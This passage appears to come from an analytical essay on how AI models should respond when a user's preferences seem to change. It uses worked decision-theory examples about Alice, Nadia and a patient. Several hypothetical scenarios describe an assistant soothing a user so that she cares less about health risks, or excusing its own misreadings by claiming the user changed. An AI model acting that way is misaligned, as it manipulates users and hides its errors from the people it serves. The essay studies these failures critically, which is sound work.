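One response is to stop looking for the right $\theta$ and restrict how an assistant may change people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They object to ParetoUD that doing nothing always passes its test, so in realistic cases it would probably often recommend doing nothing. In their own model, the assistant still tries to improve the person's wellbeing as best it can estimate it, but only with policies that meet five conditions:

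- *Inner coherence*: the assistant may add only so much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back from the end, she must not regret the course of events too much.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences may move only so far, and so fast, from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not become less accurate.
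- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence gives an idea of how they make such a condition exact. They measure the gap between the preferences expected at time $t$ under the assistant's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline $\pi_0$, then limit both each gap and the sum of them:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B$$

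where $d$ is some measure of distance, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time, $B$ is the total budget, and $T$ is the last step.

Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Alice, because once the assistant has soothed her she approves of everything it did. Epistemic integrity might protect her if the assistant soothes her by making her underestimate the risk to her health, because her beliefs have then become less accurate, whatever she thinks of the result. Kanwal and Tran can express this because they record beliefs separately from preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ cover both. But if Alice knows the risks and the assistant simply makes her care less about them, only the limit on influence could protect her.

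Separating the layers of preference also helps. Alice may want a burger on Friday and still value her health, in which case she has given in to a craving that evening and her values haven't changed. An assistant that could distinguish a craving from a change of values wouldn't treat her new request as cancelling her earlier one. But it has to infer both the layers and the beliefs from behaviour, feedback and language, so it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again with more unknowns than before.

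Kanwal and Tran don't specify the distances, limits or baseline, and they don't test the model. They say that their conditions aren't uniquely correct, and that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate where someone's existing course is already harmful, as in addiction. Designers still need a view about which changes are improvements, and they make the choice that Carroll and colleagues found unavoidable when they set $B$ and $\pi_0$. But the model lets them allow some influence without allowing all of it, which most of the eight objectives don't.

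Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, question whether values should be defined in terms of preferences at all. They list preference change among the known difficulties of that approach, along with antisocial preferences and conflicts between people, and argue for moving beyond it. Carroll and colleagues grant that a reward function may be a poor way to encode a norm, although it can reproduce any behaviour the norm requires. In Alice's case, one could ask what a conscientious dietitian owes a client who changes her mind, without adding up anyone's rewards. That question has no agreed answer either, but people have more experience in dealing with it.

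### If the assistant has misread the starting value

Carroll and colleagues assume in all their results that the assistant knows the person's reward functions. They regard this as a strength, since it shows that the difficulty would remain even with perfect knowledge. But they don't consider what happens when the assistant is wrong about $\theta_0$. The rest of this analysis extends their framework to that case, using Nadia as an example, and its conclusions aren't theirs.

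Suppose that Nadia rejects "career first", and the assistant correctly believes that she wants her evenings free today. What it does next can depend on how it explains the objection:

| Objective | If it concludes that she changed | If it concludes that it misread her |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Keeps booking work | Keeps her evenings free |
| Natural-shifts reward | Keeps booking work, unless it thinks she would have changed without it | Keeps her evenings free |
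| Myopic reward | Keeps her evenings free | Keeps her evenings free |
| ParetoUD | Acts only if a career-first Nadia would also accept the plan | Stops consulting the career-first Nadia |

Under initial reward, the outcome depends on the diagnosis. If the assistant misread her but concludes that she changed, it locks in a starting value that was never hers. Further objections won't help, because it can explain each of them as more evidence of change, and this objective gives no weight to what she wants after a change. It would book work in all of the next twenty conflicts, which she has never wanted, whereas if she had really changed, the bookings would at least match what she wanted last year.

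The opposite error is treating a change of values as a misreading. This gives Nadia her evenings but can harm Alice, because the assistant drops Alice's request that it refuse her fast food, which the initial reward was supposed to protect. It could harm the patient with medical instructions in a similar way.

Natural-shifts reward can also give the assistant a principled reason to disregard Nadia's objection. If the assistant wrongly believes that she started out career-first, and that such people rarely change on their own within a year, her objection looks like a departure from her natural course, perhaps one that the assistant itself caused. Constrained real-time reward could be worse, since an assistant that must keep her on that course might nudge her towards an ambition she never had.

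With ParetoUD, a misread value can rule out a policy even if all the person's real values favour it. Carroll and colleagues make a related point, that including an evaluation a person could never reach makes it harder for any policy to qualify. If every real version of Nadia would be glad to drop a late Thursday meeting, an imaginary version with the misread value can still prevent the assistant from dropping it. The assistant will do less for her than it should, although it is unlikely to do anything drastic.

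A wrong diagnosis matters least under myopic reward, which uses only what Nadia wants now. An assistant with this objective frees her evenings whichever explanation it accepts, as does one that replans from her current values at every step. But a wrong diagnosis still leaves the faulty method of inferring her values in place, so if she takes on extra shifts next spring to pay for a car, the assistant will put her career first again. It will then be wrong about her current values, and no objective in the table protects her from that.

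Errors about the past can also affect present actions when an assistant plans ahead, because it has to learn the transition function from past cases. Suppose Alice's assistant uses real-time reward and has tried soothing on ten earlier users whom it classed as health-first. Six of them now want fast food, so it records a success rate of 60%. But it had misread four of those six, who had wanted fast food all along. Only two of the six users who really put their health first changed, so the true rate is about 33%.

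The difference matters to Alice. If soothing works with probability $p$, trying it in week 1 has an expected total of

$$-6 + 45p + 30(1 - p) = 24 + 15p$$

The 45 comes from nine weeks of orders that she welcomes. If she isn't persuaded, the assistant can still earn the 30 by refusing for five more weeks and then ordering for four. Letting her change in her own time earns 32, so soothing her is better only if $p$ is above about 53%. At the true rate, soothing has an expected total of 29, and the assistant would leave her worries alone. But the assistant uses the recorded rate, which is too high because it mistook four old misreadings for changes of values. At that rate the expected total is 33, so it soothes her.

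## What to do while the cause of the objection is unknown

Alice's assistant was too ready to soothe her because it had recorded four misreadings as changes of values. An assistant can also mistake a change of values for a misreading, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. To respond well to Nadia's objection, an assistant therefore needs to consider how much harm each error would do as well as which explanation is more likely.

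If the assistant misread Nadia but records that her values changed, it keeps its faulty method and has a false account of her past. When she asks for advice about a new job, it may remind her how ambitious she used to be, although she only ever stayed late for the overtime pay.

If Nadia's values changed but the assistant records a misreading, it discards sound evidence and may treat real commitments as void. For example, it could conclude that it never understood her ambitions and ignore her request to keep her on the management course, even though she meant it at the time.

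### Putting numbers on the two errors

Suppose the assistant mistakes a misreading for a change in Nadia's values. It keeps using a faulty method and misreads her ten more times, and each misreading gives her about as much trouble as answering one question. If we count that trouble as one unit, the mistake causes 10 units. Suppose the opposite mistake, calling a change a misreading, causes 4 units, because the assistant discards good evidence and has to ask her again about four things it already knew. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to make the first larger, since a faulty method keeps producing errors while lost evidence can often be replaced.

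Suppose also that the assistant has ruled out any change in her circumstances that could explain why she started going home on time. The earlier test of thirty evenings then gives a 73% probability that her values changed, and for simplicity the other 27% can stand for a misreading. The expected losses are:

$$L(\text{treat as change}) = 0.27 \times 10 = 2.70$$

$$L(\text{treat as misreading}) = 0.73 \times 4 = 2.92$$

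Treating the case as a change is slightly better. If $p$ is the probability of change, the two expected losses are equal when $10(1-p) = 4p$, so treating the case as a change is better only if $p$ is above 10/14, or about 0.71. Change is nearly three times as likely as misreading here, but the decision is still close. With the more sceptical starting probability of 5%, the same evenings gave only a 40% chance of change, so treating the case as a misreading would be much better, with an expected loss of 1.6 instead of 6.

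The assistant can also ask Nadia. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a rule that goes back to the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961: take the expected benefit of acting after the answer, subtract the expected benefit of acting now, and subtract the cost of the question. If the result is positive, ask. Suppose the question costs 1, Nadia's answer is right 85% of the time whichever explanation is true, and the assistant acts on it:

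$$L(\text{ask}) = 1 + 0.27 \times 0.15 \times 10 + 0.73 \times 0.15 \times 4 \approx 1.84$$

The 1 is the penalty for asking the question. The next term covers cases in which the assistant misread her but her answer wrongly points to a change of values. The last term covers cases in which her values changed but her answer wrongly points to a misreading. Asking is better than the best guess by about 0.86.

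The best guess has an expected loss of 2.70, so even a perfect answer could save no more than that, and a question that imposes a greater burden is never worth asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this quantity, the expected regret, to model when people ask clarifying questions. It predicts that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. The burden of a question should also depend on the user. Nadia, for example, may be willing to answer one question about last year but not ten. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) examines how to train assistants to stay within the effort that users choose to spend.

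### When the answer comes from memory

People may answer a question about last year correctly less than 85% of the time. If answers are equally reliable under both explanations, asking is worthwhile only if they are right more than about 70% of the time. But people tend to remember their past values as closer to their present ones than they were, so those who have changed are more likely to answer wrongly than those the assistant misread. The table also includes the opposite case, in which a persuasive chart convinces misread people that they have changed.

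| Right if misread | Right if changed | Right overall | Expected loss, including the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.28 |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 1.84 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.69 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 3.25 |
| 95% | 60% | 69% | 2.30 |
| 60% | 95% | 86% | 2.23 |

With memory drift, only 69% of answers are right, but the question is still worth asking because most of the wrong answers lead to the less serious error. With the persuasive chart, 86% are right, but the result is worse than if 85% were right for each cause, because most of the wrong answers lead to the more serious error.

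Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a general version of the rule for asking. Their system must decide what to do when a new statement contradicts what it has stored about a user. If both errors are equally bad, a question is worth asking whenever the burden of asking plus the error rate of the answer is lower than the chance of being wrong without asking. Hossain and colleagues warn that the proof fails unless answers are equally reliable in both cases.

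They also say the theorem isn't evidence of how accurate real answers are. When they replayed the histories of 40 real users, they took the answers from labels those users had already given and treated the labels as error-free. A developer would need to measure how often people correctly answer questions about their past values, preferably by checking the answers against something they wrote at the time.

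### "You have changed" as an excuse

Asking Nadia helps only if the assistant is willing to conclude from her answer that its inference was wrong. Suppose it responds to every objection by concluding that she has changed. When she says in January that her career doesn't come first, it decides that she changed in December. When she stays late at work twice in March, it decides that she has changed back, and when she goes home early that Friday, it decides that she has changed again. Nothing she says or does can then show it that the original inference was wrong.

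*Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) deals with the same problem in economics. If a person's preferences can differ from one period to the next, a theory needs some restrictions or it will trivially fit any behaviour. In the most general setting, the theory has no testable implications without multiple observations. Similarly, an assistant that allows Nadia a new value every evening can fit anything she does, so it explains nothing. Her choices could at least contradict a claim that she held a single value for the whole of last year.

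The excuse that her values have changed is especially hard to challenge because it is about her past. If she says she never cared about promotion, the assistant can correctly reply that people who have changed often say that. Developers may make this worse if they count misreadings as errors but not changes, since they could end up training a system to report changes.

To be testable, a claim that Nadia changed should therefore make definite predictions:

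- *An approximate date.* The assistant might say "around the end of December", and should give a reason other than that this date fits her evenings best.
- *A fit with earlier choices.* If career came first until then, it should explain choices that the assistant didn't use to infer it, such as whether she applied for a senior post last spring.
- *A shift in related choices afterwards.* If she now cares less about her career in general, she should also answer fewer emails at weekends. If the claim is only that she will no longer give up her evenings, the assistant should say so before it looks at the emails.
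- *A way to fail.* If she ignored the senior post, or her choices this spring look just like last autumn's, the assistant should drop the claim.

The assistant should also infer the smallest change in values that would explain what it has seen. Adams and colleagues did something similar when they looked for the smallest variation in tastes that could explain people's purchases. Ten evenings might support "free time now outranks career" without supporting "she no longer cares about her career".

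Developers can sometimes detect that an assistant is recording its own misreadings as changes of values by looking across many users, even when they can't detect it in one. Suppose an assistant has shown one inferred value to each of 1,000 people, and about 5% of such values change in the relevant period. If the assistant has recorded 300 changes when only around 50 people changed, at least 250 of the records are probably wrong, although nobody may know which ones. This check depends on the accuracy of the 5% estimate, which would have to come from a separate study that followed people's values over time.

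"I misread you" can be just as empty, so an assistant that says it should name the faulty assumption. In Nadia's case, the assistant might have assumed that her late evenings were unpaid. Suppose 14 of last year's 20 conflicts involved paid overtime, and she worked late in 16 of the 20. If she did it for the money, most of those 16 evenings should be paid ones, for example all 14 paid evenings and 2 of the 6 unpaid ones. If she stayed for 11 of the 14 paid evenings and 5 of the 6 unpaid ones, pay made little difference, and the assistant needs to look for another faulty assumption or drop the claim that it misread her.

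The assistant shouldn't keep inventing faults in its reading of Nadia until one fits her objection. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps revising its set of possible goals to match what people do risks fitting only the latest observations. An assistant that adds "money" to its list of Nadia's values after one objection and "loyalty" after the next can explain everything she has said so far and still misread her next week. A proposed fault is more convincing if it also explains why other conclusions from the same calendar were wrong.

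### Questions that separate the explanations

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), asking has no positive information value if the answer changes neither what an agent believes, nor what it has permission to do, nor how good its later actions would be. "Do you want Thursday evening free?" is useful for planning Thursday, but Nadia would say yes whether the assistant misread her or she changed. The following questions should get different answers:

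| Question for Nadia | If the assistant misread her | If her values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Would you have stayed late last autumn if the overtime had been unpaid? | Rarely | Often |
| Would you have wanted a senior post last spring at your existing salary? Would you want it now? | No to both | Yes then, no now |
| What did you give up for your career last year that you wouldn't give up today? | Nothing, or something she gave up for another reason | A particular example |
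| Which of my other conclusions from that calendar were wrong at the time? | Often several | Few or none |

Each question has weaknesses. The overtime question tests only the assistant's suspicion about money. If Nadia had stayed because she was afraid of her manager, she would have stayed without pay too, and her answer would wrongly suggest that her values had changed. The senior post question avoids this problem, because neither fear nor the rent would make her want the job at the same salary. But she may find that situation harder to imagine. The last question reveals the assistant's conclusions to her, so it should come after the others.

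Merker and colleagues use a language model to remove features that are probably irrelevant to a task before their robot asks about them, because unnecessary questions use up people's limited attention and make their feedback worse. With the numbers used here, the assistant should ask Nadia just one question. If her answer points to a misreading, the probability that her values have changed falls to 32% and the remaining expected loss is 1.29. If asking a second question adds 1 to the loss, its answer would have to be right more than 96% of the time for it to be worth asking. If her first answer points to a change, the remaining expected loss is only 0.61, so even a perfect second question would add more loss than it could remove.

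The assistant might not need to ask Nadia anything. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that share one person's attention across several tasks. An agent that finds missing information by itself leaves the person free to help with another task, although each failed search may make the next one less likely to succeed. If Nadia has given the assistant access to her payslips, it can check the overtime there.

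### Acting before the diagnosis is settled

Whether the assistant misread Nadia or her values changed, her career doesn't come first for her today. So the assistant can stop planning around her career as soon as she objects, and find out later whether it ever came first. If she also says she wants Thursday free, the assistant can clear it.

When a person says only "That is not what I value", the assistant should first ask what she would like it to do this week. She can answer without having to remember anything, and her answer is useful whether the assistant misread her or her values changed. The assistant shouldn't assume that she wants her evenings free just because she rejected "career". If she has always worked late to pay the rent, clearing her calendar would cost her money she needs.

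If a plan is easy to reverse, the AI may not need to ask before acting. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting at once. When simulated users could correct its answers afterwards, it calculated that asking often had no benefit over acting and being corrected. In simulated cooking tasks, where its actions were final, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

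Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test it with real users, who may not bother to correct small mistakes. Nadia's corrections also fix only the plan. If the assistant books the wrong evening and she moves the booking, the assistant learns what she wants this week but not why it was wrong about last year.

Hossain and colleagues are more cautious about lasting values. Their system overwrites one only after the user has clearly contradicted it in two separate sessions, or three times in one session, which prevents a single sarcastic remark from changing the record. That is sensible for recording what Nadia values, but it would be a bad rule for her calendar, because the assistant would keep booking work until she had objected twice.

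Their system can also quarantine a doubtful new claim, storing it but not using it in replies. Nadia's assistant could instead quarantine its old conclusion, "career first". It would stop acting on that conclusion, keep the sixteen evenings as evidence, and recheck its other conclusions from the same calendar before relying on them. This avoids most of the harm of both errors while the cause is unknown. But the system drops a quarantined claim after 14 days unless new evidence supports it. With 20 conflicts a year, Nadia's assistant would see fewer than one in that time on average, so it should wait several months.

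The assistant can't always act before it knows the cause, because some actions are hard to undo and some depend on an earlier instruction. For example, Nadia might ask it to cancel her management course after having told it, "Don't let me quit." If she enrolled only because her manager insisted, that instruction may never have reflected what she wanted. If she meant it, the assistant should at least remind her of it. While it waits for her answer, it can excuse her from this week's class and keep her place until the last date for a refund.

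Medical instructions can reverse which mistake does more harm. Suppose a patient who is now confused says that the instructions she left were never what she wanted. Suppose also that wrongly treating her objection as a misreading would mean a loss of 40 instead of 4, while wrongly treating it as a change of values would mean a loss of 10. Treating it as a change is then better whenever the probability of a change is above 20%. At 73%, the expected loss is 2.7 for treating it as a change and 29.2 for treating it as a misreading.

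If the patient's answers about the past are right only 60% of the time, asking her and acting on the answer has an expected loss of about 13.8, far worse than not asking. The assistant should pass the matter to her doctors, who can check whether she later confirmed the instructions and talk to people who were there when she signed them.
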